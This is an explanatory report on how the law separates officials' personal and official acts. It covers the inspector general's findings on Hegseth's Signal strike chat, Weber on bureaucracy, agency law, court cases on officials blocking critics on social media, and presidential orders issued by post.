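| 12:55 | Kurilla emails an update with changed times | |
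| 13:46–13:48 | Kurilla emails another update | Waltz reports that a building has collapsed |
| 17:20 | | Hegseth says more strikes will continue for hours |
| 21:11 | Kurilla emails a summary of the day | |

Hegseth sent the strike schedule at 11:44, about half an hour before the first F-18 jets were due to take off at 12:15. Their strike window would start at 13:45, when attack drones would also take off. A second group of jets would launch at 14:10, and the drones would reach their targets at 14:15. At 15:36, the second F-18 strike would begin and ships would fire the first Tomahawk missiles. Hegseth also wrote that a "Target Terrorist" was at his known location.

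Much of this closely followed Kurilla's email. The chat and the email both contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC." The inspector general found further evidence that the email was the source, because the times in the chat matched it and not Kurilla's 12:55 update, which changed some of them.

The chat's timetable was out of date before the first bombs fell. Hegseth had promised more to follow, but nobody posted the corrected times. People who relied on the chat had the previous night's plan, without the three updates sent through official channels that day. The outdated times did no known harm, though Hegseth said he had posted the timetable because the others would soon be notifying partner countries.

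### Power to declassify and permission to use Signal

Hegseth's defence rests on his position as an original classification authority, an official who can decide whether information needs to be secret. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, gives agency heads this power. Hegseth wrote that he took "non-specific general details" from the email, judged them either unclassified or safe to declassify, and typed them into the chat as an unclassified summary.

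The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted that Hegseth had this power. He can overrule any other classification authority in the department, including Kurilla, and only the president can overrule him. Investigators also found that Central Command had correctly classified its email as SECRET, because its guide assigns that level to aircraft movements. They described what Hegseth sent as "sensitive, nonpublic, operational information" that he had determined did not require classification, and they did not conclude that he had disclosed classified information.

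The investigators stopped short of finding that Hegseth had declassified the information in the usual way. The department's manual requires officials to mark information as declassified before handling it as unclassified. In mid-April, a Central Command official told investigators that the emails were still classified and that, to the command's knowledge, nobody had asked to change this. Hegseth explained his decision to the investigators in July, and they cited no record of it from March. He may well have made the decision in his head before typing, but then only he could say so, which is a weak basis for handling a strike plan.

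The inspector general did find that Hegseth had broken a different rule, Defense Department Instruction 8170.01 on electronic messaging. The instruction bars staff from using messaging services outside the department's control for "nonpublic" information, meaning anything not cleared for public release, however secure the service appears. It also bars them from using personal accounts for official business merely for convenience.

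Declassifying a document does not clear it for release. Even if Hegseth's timetable was no longer classified when he typed it, it was still nonpublic, and he sent it through an unapproved app on a personal phone. His power over classification did not change which channels he could use. Similarly, the transport minister may have the authority to stop the port payment and still break the ministry's rules by sending the order from a private phone.

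The instruction's exception, described in section one, applies only if all three of its conditions hold. Hegseth could make a fair case that his message served the government's mission, and perhaps that there was an emergency or other critical mission need, since a military operation was about to begin. He would find it much harder to argue that official systems were unavailable, impractical or unreliable, because investigators found that he had several secure ways to give the other officials the details they needed. His own statement weakens that argument further. To show that the message was harmless, he wrote that it contained nothing of substance that had not also gone through official channels. But if the other officials were already getting the information securely, he had little need to send it on Signal.

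Hegseth might have argued that, as head of the department, he could approve his own exception, but he did not claim this in his statement. The instruction lets the secretary's office and the heads of the department's components approve some official uses of outside apps. The Pentagon had reissued it on 12 March, three days before the strikes, without a clear approval procedure. A secretary can presumably have the instruction rewritten, but it applies to him until he does.

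The inspector general also rejected Hegseth's claim that the details could not have endangered anyone. If the Houthis had seen them, they might have moved people and equipment or prepared to counter the attack, which could have harmed US pilots. Hegseth had argued that any observer in the area could have seen what he described, but his message gave the jets' schedule for the next four hours, and an observer could only have seen them once they launched. He was right that he named no target or place, which would have limited what the Houthis could do with the message, though any commander who thought he might be a target could have left the building he was in.

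### The phone and the other chats

Investigators asked for Hegseth's phone and his Signal messages. A senior official in his office refused to hand over the phone. The office supplied the screenshots from 27 March, but the chat had been set to delete messages after a week, so these began only after the strikes had started and did not include the 11:44 message. Investigators therefore used The Atlantic's transcript, with the magazine's permission. It was the most complete copy of the discussion, and it came from a member who should not have been in the chat.

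The inspector general found that Hegseth and his office had failed to keep the messages as federal law requires. The Pentagon later received a fuller version of the chat from the White House during a lawsuit, but would not share it with the inspector general because the department had not created it. The screenshots show that after Goldberg's first article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account cut the deletion timer to eight hours.

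A Pentagon lawyer sent an unsigned statement defending Hegseth. It attributed the missing messages to the timer, which someone else had set, and to his busy travel schedule. It also cast doubt on The Atlantic's transcript, because at least one message on Hegseth's phone was not in it. Vance sent one such message, a remark about the chat being dead, after Goldberg had left, so Goldberg's copy could not have included it. Hegseth had in any case confirmed the 11:44 message himself.

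Eight officials told investigators that Hegseth had used Signal on his personal phone for official business outside the Houthi group, and five of them identified other chats. One official said Hegseth and others used the chats to arrange meetings, respond to journalists and tell staff to check their official email. Another described a group called "Defense Team Huddle", which included people from outside the department. Hegseth sometimes assigned staff tasks there, such as drafting a directive for him to issue or checking a claim on social media.

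An instruction to draft a directive is fairly low-risk, because the directive still has to go through the department before it binds anyone. An official made a more serious claim, that Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in the Defense Team Huddle chat. Investigators could not check this without the phone, so it remains an allegation. Hegseth's office withheld the most direct evidence that might have disproved it.

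Hegseth could also use the phone from his desk in the secretary's secure suite at the Pentagon, where phones are not allowed. At his request, his junior military assistant had the communications team find a way around the ban. On 27 February 2025, about two weeks before the strikes, the team ran a cable from a keyboard, mouse and monitor on his desk to the phone, which stayed outside the suite, so that he could read and answer messages.

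Defense Department staff connected Hegseth's personal phone to his desk. Hegseth wrote that he wanted to receive "non-official" communications more easily during the day. He and the team that built the connection said it complied with security rules. Officials had removed it by late April, before investigators could see it working, so the investigators reached no conclusion on compliance. Clinton, by contrast, privately paid people to run her private server, and State Department technicians could not help when it failed. Hegseth's staff may have protected the secure room, but they also made it easier for him to use a personal channel at work, including for the official business that eight officials described.

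### The administration's replies

On the first day, the National Security Council said the chat "appears to be authentic", and President Donald Trump told reporters he had not known about it (OPB, *Trump officials texted war plans to a group chat*, 2025). The next day, Hegseth told the press that nobody had been "texting war plans", and Gabbard and Ratcliffe told Congress that the chat had contained no classified information.

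Goldberg had at first withheld the strike details in case they were classified. After these denials, The Atlantic published them. Waltz replied in a post, quoted in Reuters' *Factbox-Transcript of US attack plans shared with journalist* (2025), "No locations. No sources & methods. NO WAR PLANS." The messages gave no map reference, but Waltz himself had told the group that US forces had positively identified the Houthis' top missile expert walking into his girlfriend's building. He had not explained how they knew, but a Houthi reader would have learned that the expert had been under surveillance.

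By September, while the inquiry was still running, Hegseth was telling senior officers that the inspector general system had been "weaponized" and that he was overhauling it (Defense One, 2025). When the findings became public in December, he wrote, "No classified information. Total exoneration. Case closed." The first claim goes further than the inspector general did, and the second is wrong, because investigators found that he had broken the messaging rule and the law on records. Just Security's *Questions Lawmakers Should Ask About Inspector General Report on Signalgate* reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, called the talk of exoneration "total baloney".

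Klepper and colleagues note that several lawmakers complained of a double standard, because a junior service member who did the same would have faced dismissal or severe discipline. An earlier case gives the complaint some support. In 2021 the inspector general found that Brett Goldstein, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, had used an unauthorised messaging app for official business and condoned his staff's use of it. The inspector general recommended that the then defence secretary take appropriate action.

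The inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth, on the grounds that his case was one example of a wider problem. The only recommendation went to Central Command, which had sent the plan over the right network but had not labelled each paragraph of its emails with a classification level. There was also a practical difficulty, since only the president could have disciplined Hegseth.

### A department-wide problem

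On the same day, the DoD Office of Inspector General published a companion report reviewing seven of its own investigations from 2021 to 2024, all of which had found staff using outside messaging systems against policy. The office had made 48 recommendations in those investigations, and 22 were still open in September 2025.

The cases have different causes. In Romania, US Air Force staff who were moving military equipment to Ukraine sent official information over public networks from personal devices. Their command had not given them the equipment to do the job on approved systems or guidance on what was classified. Goldstein's staff do not seem to have had that excuse. Four of his 11 subordinates said there was a perception that people used the app to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules.

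Hegseth's case looks more like Goldstein's than the one in Romania, because Hegseth had approved equipment and people to operate it. This makes the inspector general's main remedy seem inadequate. The companion report recommends special training for political appointees, generals and admirals, with a test at the end, and the inspector general expected this to end the violations. Training helps people who do not know the rule. Hegseth responded to the investigation by saying he had done nothing wrong, and he has since told an interviewer that he does not live with regrets.

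The Pentagon's intelligence and security office also concluded that people knew the policy and were not complying with it. In an earlier survey, 96% of the department's components that replied had said their people knew the risks of using outside apps for nonpublic information. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because security representatives answered for everyone in their component.

Better official tools would help officials who break the rule because they cannot otherwise do their work. The inspector general recommended that the department provide an easy-to-use system that works on phones, allows group chats, connects to other agencies and foreign partners, and keeps records. Just Security suggests that Congress could require such an app and set clearer penalties for senior officials, including cabinet members. The penalties seem more relevant to Hegseth, who already had good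 tools available.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. The inspector general asked the intelligence and security office to measure it across the department, and the office refused. It said it had no authority to search phones broadly, that staff may have Signal on government phones for personal use, and that a survey asking people to admit to breaking the rules would not produce useful answers. It offered instead to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027, asking leaders whether they know of such use and whether they have done anything about it. The leaders would be told not to ask their staff directly.

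## How law separates the person from the office

Clinton kept official mail on a server in her family's house, and Hegseth's staff wired his personal phone to his Pentagon desk. Modern governments are supposed to keep an official's work separate from the official's home and belongings. The German sociologist Max Weber described this separation in an essay on bureaucracy published soon after his death in 1920. Courts draw a similar line when they decide whether an official was acting for the government or as a private citizen.

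### The bureau and the household

*Bureaucracy*, Oregon State University's English reprint of Weber's essay, uses "bureau" to mean the officials of a public office together with their equipment and files. In Weber's account, the bureau is separate from the official's home, public money from the official's own, and business letters from private ones. Officials run the office from written documents, which they preserve, and the office usually continues under a new holder after it has finished its original task.

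These arrangements support each other. A new minister can continue the last one's work only if the files stay behind. Staff can tell whose orders to follow because, as Weber explained, laws or regulations divide an organisation's work into fixed areas of responsibility. He added that modern officials owe loyalty to the purposes of the office, whereas a vassal owed it to a lord.

Through much of history, Weber thought, rulers carried out important business through personal trustees, table companions and court servants. Nobody defined these people's powers precisely, he wrote in *Bureaucracy*, and the ruler created each commission for the case at hand. Weber called rule patrimonial when the ruler treated administration as a personal affair and political power as part of his own property. Under such a ruler, it would have made little sense to ask whether a letter to a tax collector was private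 or official.

Weber was describing pure types, and real governments mix them. The Signal group on the Yemen strikes had a patrimonial side, since Waltz created it himself and no rule fixed what its members could decide. But the order to the armed forces went down a chain of command set by law. Weber also expected personal ties to survive the creation of offices. Followers do not easily forget their claims on a chief, and he thought conflict between the prestige of a position and that of a person was typical in many periods.

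### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, including institutions. It distinguishes actual from apparent authority to decide who bears the loss when someone exceeds their powers.

Suppose the port contractor is a private company. Its directors tell the purchasing manager not to spend more than $50,000 without their approval, but they don't tell anyone outside the company. She orders an $80,000 crane motor from a supplier that has filled her orders for years. She has no actual authority to buy it, but the company probably has to pay, because it gave her the title and honoured all her earlier orders. The law puts the loss on the company because it could have warned its suppliers about the limit.

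Apparent authority has to come from something the company did. If a stranger printed business cards calling himself the purchasing manager, the supplier would have no claim against the company, however convincing the cards were.

Governments are generally bound only by what their officials have actual authority to do. If the transport ministry's purchasing officer went over a spending limit set by regulation, the supplier usually couldn't enforce the order, even after years of dealing with the same officer. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho told a local committee acting for a federal insurer that they were replanting 400 acres of failed winter wheat with spring wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought then destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay because a published regulation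 excluded replanted wheat. The Court sided with the insurer by five votes to four.

The main justification is that legislatures, and agencies acting under their laws, decide what officials may do and spend. If an official's assurances could bind the treasury, officials could enlarge their own powers by misstating them. The limits are also public, so outsiders can in theory check them. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that every farmer knew what was in the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes its regulations. His objection is persuasive for farmers, but much less so for a ministry's finance director, who can look up the rule or ask the legal department.

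The rule is less strict in practice, because an official with the power to make a purchase can often approve an unauthorised one afterwards. International law treats responsibility for wrongs differently. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A foreign government can hardly be expected to know the limits another state sets on its officials.

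### The city manager's Facebook page

The leading American case on officials' personal accounts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lindke v. Freed* (2024). James Freed had been on Facebook for years when he became city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, in 2014. He updated his public page to describe himself as "Daddy to Lucy, Husband to Jessie" and as the city's chief administrative officer. He posted mainly about his personal life but also shared news about leaf collection and rebuilding the boat launch. According to the Court, when a reader asked whether residents could keep chickens, Freed replied that they could, and that they should call the planning department for details.

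During the pandemic a resident, Kevin Lindke, commented on the page that the city's response was "abysmal". Freed deleted his comments and eventually blocked him. Lindke sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using state or local government power. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so Lindke had to show state action, meaning conduct attributable to the government. If Freed had acted privately, he was exercising his own free-speech rights by choosing what appeared on his page.

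Federal appeals courts had disagreed about how to tell whether an officeholder's account was personal or official. Several looked at whether the officeholder used the title and other signs of office on the account and regularly discussed government business there. The Sixth Circuit, which heard Lindke's case, was stricter. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, it treated an account as official only if state law required the officeholder to have it, government staff or resources helped run it, or it belonged to the office itself. Freed won under that test.

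The Supreme Court unanimously replaced these approaches with a two-part test. An official's social-media activity is state action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use that authority in the post.

The authority can come from written law or from a custom so settled that it works like law. *When Can a Public Official Face Liability for Blocking Users* (Nickodem, 2024) adds that power over a subject may also include power to speak about it officially, as it might for a senior official in charge of a state's highways. But the authority must cover the matter in question. If a city manager with no role in public health posted a list of restaurants that had failed inspections, deleting rude replies to it would not be state action.

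Lindke had relied heavily on how official the page looked. This resembles an argument from apparent authority, and a weak one, since Freed had written the profile himself. The Court answered that state authority must be "real, not a mirage", in a passage that Rieders Travis' *Civil Rights-State Action-Facebook Posting* reproduces. Some appeals courts had suggested that apparent authority could be enough for state action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials’ Use of Social Media* (2024), but the ruling ended that. Officials who misuse a power they really have can still be state actors. A police officer who makes an unlawful arrest, for example, is still using the government's power.

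An official's speech counts as state action only if the official purports to use official authority, a requirement that protects private speech. The Court imagined a school board president who announces at a board meeting that pandemic restrictions are over, then tells friends the same thing at a barbecue the next evening. Only the announcement is state action, even if the words are identical.

Labels help show whether a post is personal or official. If Freed's page had carried a notice saying it was personal, a court would have presumed, strongly but not conclusively, that all his posts were personal. If an account is named for the city or passes from each city manager to the next, its posts are more likely to be official. But a mayor who streams a council meeting only on a "personal" page is still acting for the city, because a label cannot make government business private.

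### Three posts on one page

The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Freed had acted for Port Huron. As a simpler example of the test, suppose a city manager has the power to suspend parking rules and announce the suspension, and runs an unlabelled page with three posts.

One post is a photo of a city official's sleeping daughter. The city gave him no authority over that subject, and he isn't claiming to use any. He can delete any comment on the photo, even a complaint about the city budget, because a court reviewing the deletion looks only at the post the comment was on.

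Another post links to a parking notice that is already on the city's website. He has authority over parking, but he is only sharing public information, as any resident could, so the post is probably personal. A court might decide otherwise if city staff had written the post for him during working hours.

In the last post, the manager cites the city's parking ordinance and suspends enforcement for the weekend. The post has immediate legal effect, and he announces the change nowhere else. This is an official act, and deleting a critical reply to it would be state action. The critic would still have to show that the deletion violated the First Amendment, for example because the manager objected to the opinion in the reply.

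If a deputy with no power over parking published the same words on an equally official-looking page, the post would fail the test for lack of authority. Courts use the test to decide whether the government is responsible for what an official did on social media, but it does not settle whether staff must carry out what a post announces.

Blocking is riskier for the manager than deleting. Facebook's blocking tool covers a whole page, so if he blocks a woman who insulted him under the family photo, she also can't comment on the parking announcement. If she wanted to comment on even one official post, the block is state action. This is why the Court warned officials about "mixed use" accounts.

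National Review objected that the Court never properly explained why moderating comments on a private website depends on government power. It also complained that the ruling makes blocking, the best defence against persistent harassment, the most legally dangerous option. The second complaint is fair, particularly for local officials who have no staff to moderate a page. But officials choose to put parking announcements and family photos on the same page, and they can avoid most of the problem by opening a separate account.

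### The school board case

The Supreme Court decided *O'Connor-Ratcliff v. Garnier* on the same day and sent it back for the lower court to apply the new test. Michelle O'Connor-Ratcliff and T.J. Zane had set up public social-media pages for their 2014 campaigns for the school board in Poway, California, and kept using them after they won. Two parents, Christopher and Kimberly Garnier, repeatedly criticised the board on those pages. Christopher Garnier's account once posted 226 identical replies on O'Connor-Ratcliff's Twitter feed within ten minutes. In October 2017 the two board members blocked the parents.

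In *Christopher Garnier v. Michelle O'connor-Ratcliff* (2025), the Ninth Circuit again ruled for the parents. It found O'Connor-Ratcliff's authority in the board's bylaws, which encouraged members to communicate electronically with the public and gave examples such as sending out meeting agendas. The bylaws also authorized the board president to make public statements for the board, and O'Connor-Ratcliff was president when she blocked the parents.

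O'Connor-Ratcliff pointed out that the district had never approved her pages as official platforms. The judges replied that the official, not the account, must have the authority, so a person with power to speak for the district can use that power on a page the district neither owns nor controls. In July 2016, she had announced on Facebook that the district's superintendent had been dismissed, before the district published its own statement. She also had a separate private account for family and friends, which made it harder to argue that her public pages were personal.

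She did not have to pay damages, because the courts had found her immune, but she had to unblock the parents. Zane's term had ended in December 2022, so the court ordered the case against him dismissed as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute. His history of blocking had not changed, but he no longer held an office whose power he could misuse.

### President Trump's Twitter account

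The best-known case about an official blocking people on social media set no lasting precedent. Donald Trump opened @realDonaldTrump in 2009, as a private citizen, and as president used it to announce appointments and policies, with help from White House staff. In 2017, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and seven people he had blocked sued him, arguing that he was using a nominally personal account as an extension of his office.

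The Justice Department argued that Trump's blocking of users was a personal decision because he had created the account before he was president and would keep it afterwards. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled against him, relying on his extensive use of the account for official business.

Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, and he left office twelve days later. The Knight First Amendment Institute wanted the Supreme Court to leave the appeals court's ruling in place, according to its *Social Media Blocking*. The justices instead vacated the ruling that April and ordered the case dismissed as moot.

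National Review thought the ban had undermined the ruling, because a forum that a company can close belongs to the company. Justice Clarence Thomas had raised a similar doubt when the case ended. The company's control matters to whether an account is a public forum, but it doesn't show that Trump was acting privately when he blocked people. A mayor who throws a critic out of a public hearing in a rented hall is still acting for the city, even though the owner can end the lease.

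Trump's use of the account would probably have met the *Lindke* test. He had clear authority to announce presidential decisions, he announced some of them first on the account, and government staff helped him post. Katie Fallow, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, made the same connection in *Knight Institute Comments on Supreme Court Ruling on Public Officials*, though she had an obvious interest in reading *Lindke* as a vindication.

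### How lower courts have used the test

Applying the test has often meant a long search for where an official's authority comes from, despite what a 2026 opinion from Tennessee's attorney general calls its "apparent simplicity". When Lindke's case returned to the Sixth Circuit in August 2024, the judges decided they needed more evidence and sent the case back to the trial court, as Courthouse News' *Blocked by city manager, Facebook user gets second chance at discovery* reported. They also held that the source of an official's authority to speak for the government need not mention social media, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

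The sharpest disagreement is over legislators. Jeremy Faison, a Tennessee state representative, renamed his Facebook page "State Representative Jeremy Faison" in 2019. The page had about 13,000 followers and a button for emailing his government address. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that Faison could block a critic and delete the critic's comments. The judge reasoned that an individual legislator never speaks for the state, and that legislators can act for it only collectively, by voting. Four days earlier, a federal court in Louisiana had also ruled for a legislator, in *Detiege v. Jackson*.

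Eric Goldman attacks the Tennessee ruling in *Court Greenlights Politician’s Censorship of Social Media Comments*, arguing that by the same reasoning Faison could hold a town hall about his legislative work and cut off the microphone whenever he disliked a question. Vanderbilt Law School's *When a Town Hall Moves Online, Do Our First Amendment Rights Disappear* calls such decisions a troubling trend. The school's legal clinic worked on the case against Faison, so the school is not neutral.

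In the Louisiana appeal, NCAC's *Detiege Amicus Brief* (2025) argues that custom and usage give legislators authority to speak for the state on their accounts. That seems to be the critics' best argument, since the Supreme Court expressly accepted custom as a source of authority. They would have to show that the state itself has long treated such statements as its own, not just that every legislator has a Facebook page. The Tennessee judge accepted that talking to constituents online may be customary, but did not think this made it speech for the state.

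A difference in written rules may reconcile the Tennessee and Poway rulings. O'Connor-Ratcliff also argued that a school board acts only by majority vote, but she lost, and her board's bylaws described individual members' communications as part of the job. The judge in Faison's case found nothing comparable. If that difference explains the results, legislatures have a strange incentive to leave their members' duty to communicate unwritten, because doing so can reduce the members' exposure to lawsuits.

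When a page belongs to the government, there is no need to decide whether the account is personal. In 2026 a federal judge held that a Navy submarine base in Georgia had violated an army veteran's rights by banning him from its Facebook page (Gibbs, 2026, *Court upholds veteran's First Amendment rights*). The veteran had questioned how the base handled a power outage.

But even on an official page, it can be unclear who did what. *Booterbaugh v. City of Morrow* (N.D. Ga. 2026) concerns a city page that the mayor and five employees could all manage. Aaron Booterbaugh criticised the mayor there in July 2022 and soon found that he could no longer open the page from his personal account. The city denied that anyone had blocked him. When he asked for its list of blocked users, the city attorney replied that the platform, not the city, held it. The city produced the list in November 2023, but it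 was empty. Booterbaugh says the city had erased the evidence by unblocking him that January.

### Can a president be separated from the presidency?

Freed, O'Connor-Ratcliff and Faison each held one position among many in a government. Some lawyers think the presidency is different. The US Constitution places "the executive Power" in "a President", and supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that all of that power belongs to one person and that everyone else in the executive branch uses a share of it on the president's behalf. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 1988 dissent that the clause covers not "some of the executive power, but all of the executive power".

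Defenders give democratic reasons as well as textual ones. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a single executive could act quickly and keep secrets, and that the public would know whom to blame. Modern defenders add that voters choose the president but not the civil service. On this view, officials who claim loyalty to "the institution" against the president's wishes are putting their own preferences above the result of an election.

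The Supreme Court has accepted that a president's personal and official affairs cannot always be clearly separated. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president is "the only person who alone composes a branch of government". Four years later, in *Trump v. United States*, he wrote that "unlike anyone else, the President is a branch of government", and the Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Taken at face value, these statements could mean that a president's instruction carries the power of the office even when it comes from a personal phone.

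The usual reply is that the president's powers also come from law. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Nobody doubted that the order was Truman's. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down the order because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress gave him the power to issue it.

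The unitary executive theory does not really contradict this, because it concerns who controls the executive power. A person can believe that the president controls all of it and still accept that it has legal limits. Richard Nixon went further in 1977, when he told the interviewer David Frost that if the president does something, "that means that it is not illegal". That claim is hard to reconcile with *Youngstown*.

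Even the immunity ruling depends on separating the person from the office. It does not protect unofficial acts, and Roberts noted that a president may sometimes speak as a candidate or party leader. Trump's lawyers had relied on the same distinction in the Twitter case when they called his blocking of users personal, as had Congress when it made presidential papers public property in 1978.

The Constitution also allows a president's powers to pass to someone else while the president remains in office. On 19 November 2021, President Joe Biden transferred his powers to Vice President Kamala Harris for 85 minutes while he was under anaesthesia for a medical procedure. If he had woken and texted an order to the defence secretary before taking his powers back, the message would have been a genuine one from the elected president, but he would have had no authority to give the order.

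Defenders of the broader view have a stronger argument when they ask who inside the executive branch could correct a president. A finance director who doubts a minister's order can take it to someone more senior. Nobody in the executive branch outranks the president, so an official who doubts a presidential order has to compare it with the law, usually with help from lawyers who also answer to the president. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made the branch's employees follow his and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law in their official work.

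## Orders given by social-media post

Before a US president issues an executive order, the White House budget office normally reviews its substance and the Justice Department checks that it is legal, according to Good Authority, a website that publishes political scientists' analysis. The final text cites the power the president is using. Donald Trump has often announced decisions on social media before these steps, or without them. Officials then had to work out whether a post was an order, and sometimes a court later had to do the same.

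### What makes a post an order

No law specifies which medium a commander in chief must use to give orders. Scott Anderson, a former State Department legal adviser, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Could Military Orders Via Tweet Return In Trump's Second Term?* that a president's order to the armed forces need not be in writing. Much the same is true of orders to civilian agencies. Presidents use more than 20 types of directive, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, considers them all equal in legal effect.

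Whether a social-media post counts as an order depends more on its content than its form. Butch Bracknell, a retired Marine Corps lawyer, draws four criteria from US military law. A president's order counts if its subject falls within the president's authority, it is lawful and authentic, and it gives direction the recipient can understand. He thinks a tweet can meet all four.

An official with authority over a subject can still give an unlawful order about it. In 2020 Trump, as commander-in-chief, threatened on Twitter to strike dozens of Iranian cultural sites. The Pentagon considered such strikes unlawful and took no steps towards them, and he eventually dropped the matter.

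The most common problem with posts is that they are unclear. A military order normally goes through staff who work out which units will act, when, and how much freedom they have. A president who tweets an order leaves that work to the reader, which is why Bracknell calls the habit "legal but it is a terrible practice". Anderson doubts that a court would punish troops for failing to act at once on a post, because posts are usually too vague to carry out without explanation.

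The Justice Department said in a freedom-of-information lawsuit in 2017 that Trump's tweets were official statements of the president, but argued that they had not confirmed the existence of the records the plaintiffs wanted. Calling the tweets official did not make each one an order, since many official statements tell nobody to do anything. In the same period, the department's lawyers told another court that Trump's blocking of users on the same account was personal. The two positions are compatible because publishing a statement and blocking a reader are separate acts, but the government benefited from calling the tweets official in one case and the blocking personal in the other.

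Judges have not treated every presidential tweet as official. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, examined nearly three dozen of Trump's tweets about the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. He found that almost all were the unofficial acts of a candidate trying to stay in office, according to CBS News' *From Truth Social to judicial decisions*.

Trump wrote most of his best-known posts on personal accounts. *Sheer Force of Tweet* (Bodnar, 2019) describes @realDonaldTrump on Twitter as Trump's personal account and @POTUS, which he took over from Barack Obama, as the official one. By then the official account only repeated posts from the personal one. Trump uses the same personal handle on Truth Social, a platform owned by a company he founded, where he began posting in 2022 while out of office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has a personal account on X, but he announced his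 measures against the AI company Anthropic on @SecWar, the account that carries his office's title.

Whether an account was personal or official has made little difference to whether officials obeyed orders posted on it. Bracknell's criteria do not mention the kind of account, and even the *Lindke* test concerns the official's authority rather than the account's. Trump had opened his account as a businessman, but people understood that he was writing on it as president.

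### Waiting for a formal order

At 8:55 a.m. on 26 July 2017, Trump tweeted that he had consulted his generals and that the government would "not accept or allow" something, but the tweet ended before he said what. Nine minutes later he finished the sentence in a second tweet, saying that transgender people could not serve in the armed forces in any capacity. BuzzFeed News reported that, between the two tweets, some people at the Pentagon worried he was about to announce a strike on North Korea.

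The next day, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the heads of the armed services that the existing policy would stay in place until the defence secretary had received the president's direction and issued guidance on carrying it out. Dunford had no reason to doubt that the tweets were genuine or that a president could set personnel policy. But Trump had given no starting date and had not explained what should happen to transgender people already serving.

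Trump signed a memorandum on 25 August telling the military to return to its earlier policy, but he gave the defence secretary several months to plan the change and barred action against serving members in the meantime. An officer who had started discharging people on the day of the tweets would therefore have gone further than the president's formal order.

A federal judge partly blocked the policy that October and quoted Trump's tweets announcing it in the first sentence of her opinion. According to Bodnar, the judge observed that the announcement had lacked the formality and deliberation that usually accompany a major change. Dunford's caution protected service members from a vague instruction, but the court still used the tweets as evidence of how Trump had reached his decision.

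A 2019 case was harder because the instruction was clear. A military jury had convicted Eddie Gallagher, a Navy SEAL, of posing for a photograph with the corpse of an Islamic State prisoner. The Navy then planned a review that could have stripped him of his Trident pin, the SEAL badge. On 21 November Trump tweeted that the Navy would "NOT be taking away" the pin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy secretary, Richard Spencer, told Trump that he needed the instruction in writing for it to count as an official order.

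Spencer already had an order by Bracknell's criteria. The Navy was under Trump's command, the tweet was clearly his, and its meaning was clear. As a civilian, Spencer was not bound by military law, but no law entitled him to a signed document. His request makes more sense as a demand for confirmation. A Navy secretary might reasonably want to know that the president had heard the case for the review before overruling it.

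Spencer never received the document. Three days after the tweet, Defense Secretary Mark Esper dismissed him, saying Spencer had secretly proposed a deal over the case to the White House. Esper then cancelled the review and said Trump had told him directly to let Gallagher keep the pin. This spoken instruction achieved what the tweet had not, and it went to a named superior who could question the president and then pass the order down.

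### A declassification that declassified nothing

On 6 October 2020 Trump tweeted that he had "fully authorized the total Declassification" of all documents about the Russia investigation and the Clinton email inquiry. He added, "No redactions!" Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed News reporter, was already suing for the FBI's interview reports from the Russia investigation. He asked the judge, Reggie Walton, to order their release in full.

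The power to declassify is one of the president's clearest, and Trump had worded his tweets as if he had already made the decision. But the Justice Department told Walton that, according to the White House counsel's office, the tweets were not a declassification order. Walton wanted to hear this from Trump or from someone who had spoken to him about it. On 20 October the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told the court in a sworn statement that Trump had said to him that the tweets were not "self-executing declassification orders" and did not require the release of any particular document. Meadows said Trump had been referring to power he had already given the attorney general to declassify papers for a review.

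That explanation is hard to reconcile with the words "total" and "no redactions". But the tweet would have been very difficult to carry out because Trump had not identified any documents. Agencies would have had to guess which files pertained to the investigation and whether he meant to expose the informants named in them. An FBI archivist who relied on the tweet to release a file the next morning would have disclosed information the government still considered secret.

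That July, a federal appeals court in New York had rejected a similar argument by The New York Times, which claimed that Trump had declassified the existence of a CIA programme by tweeting about ending payments to Syrian rebels. The judges ruled against the newspaper partly because they thought that even a president must follow established procedures to declassify something. Hegseth later took the opposite position from Trump, who had publicly announced a declassification and then denied making one. Hegseth claimed to have declassified the strike schedule he sent over Signal, but he had not recorded the decision anywhere.

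### A message to the attorney general

On 20 September 2025 Trump posted a message to Attorney General Pam Bondi on Truth Social that began "Pam:". He complained that nothing was happening to three of his opponents: James Comey, who had led the FBI during the Clinton email inquiry; Senator Adam Schiff; and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. Trump said he could not delay any longer and demanded justice "NOW!!!" The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had meant to send the message to Bondi privately.

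Trump did not write that he was directing Bondi to do anything, and he named no charge, but the Justice Department moved faster than the Pentagon had after either of the earlier military tweets. The top federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia had left the day before, after Trump said he wanted him out. On the evening of the post, Trump announced that he wanted Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide and his former personal lawyer, to take over. Bondi appointed her within two days. A grand jury indicted Comey on 25 September, and another indicted James on 9 October.

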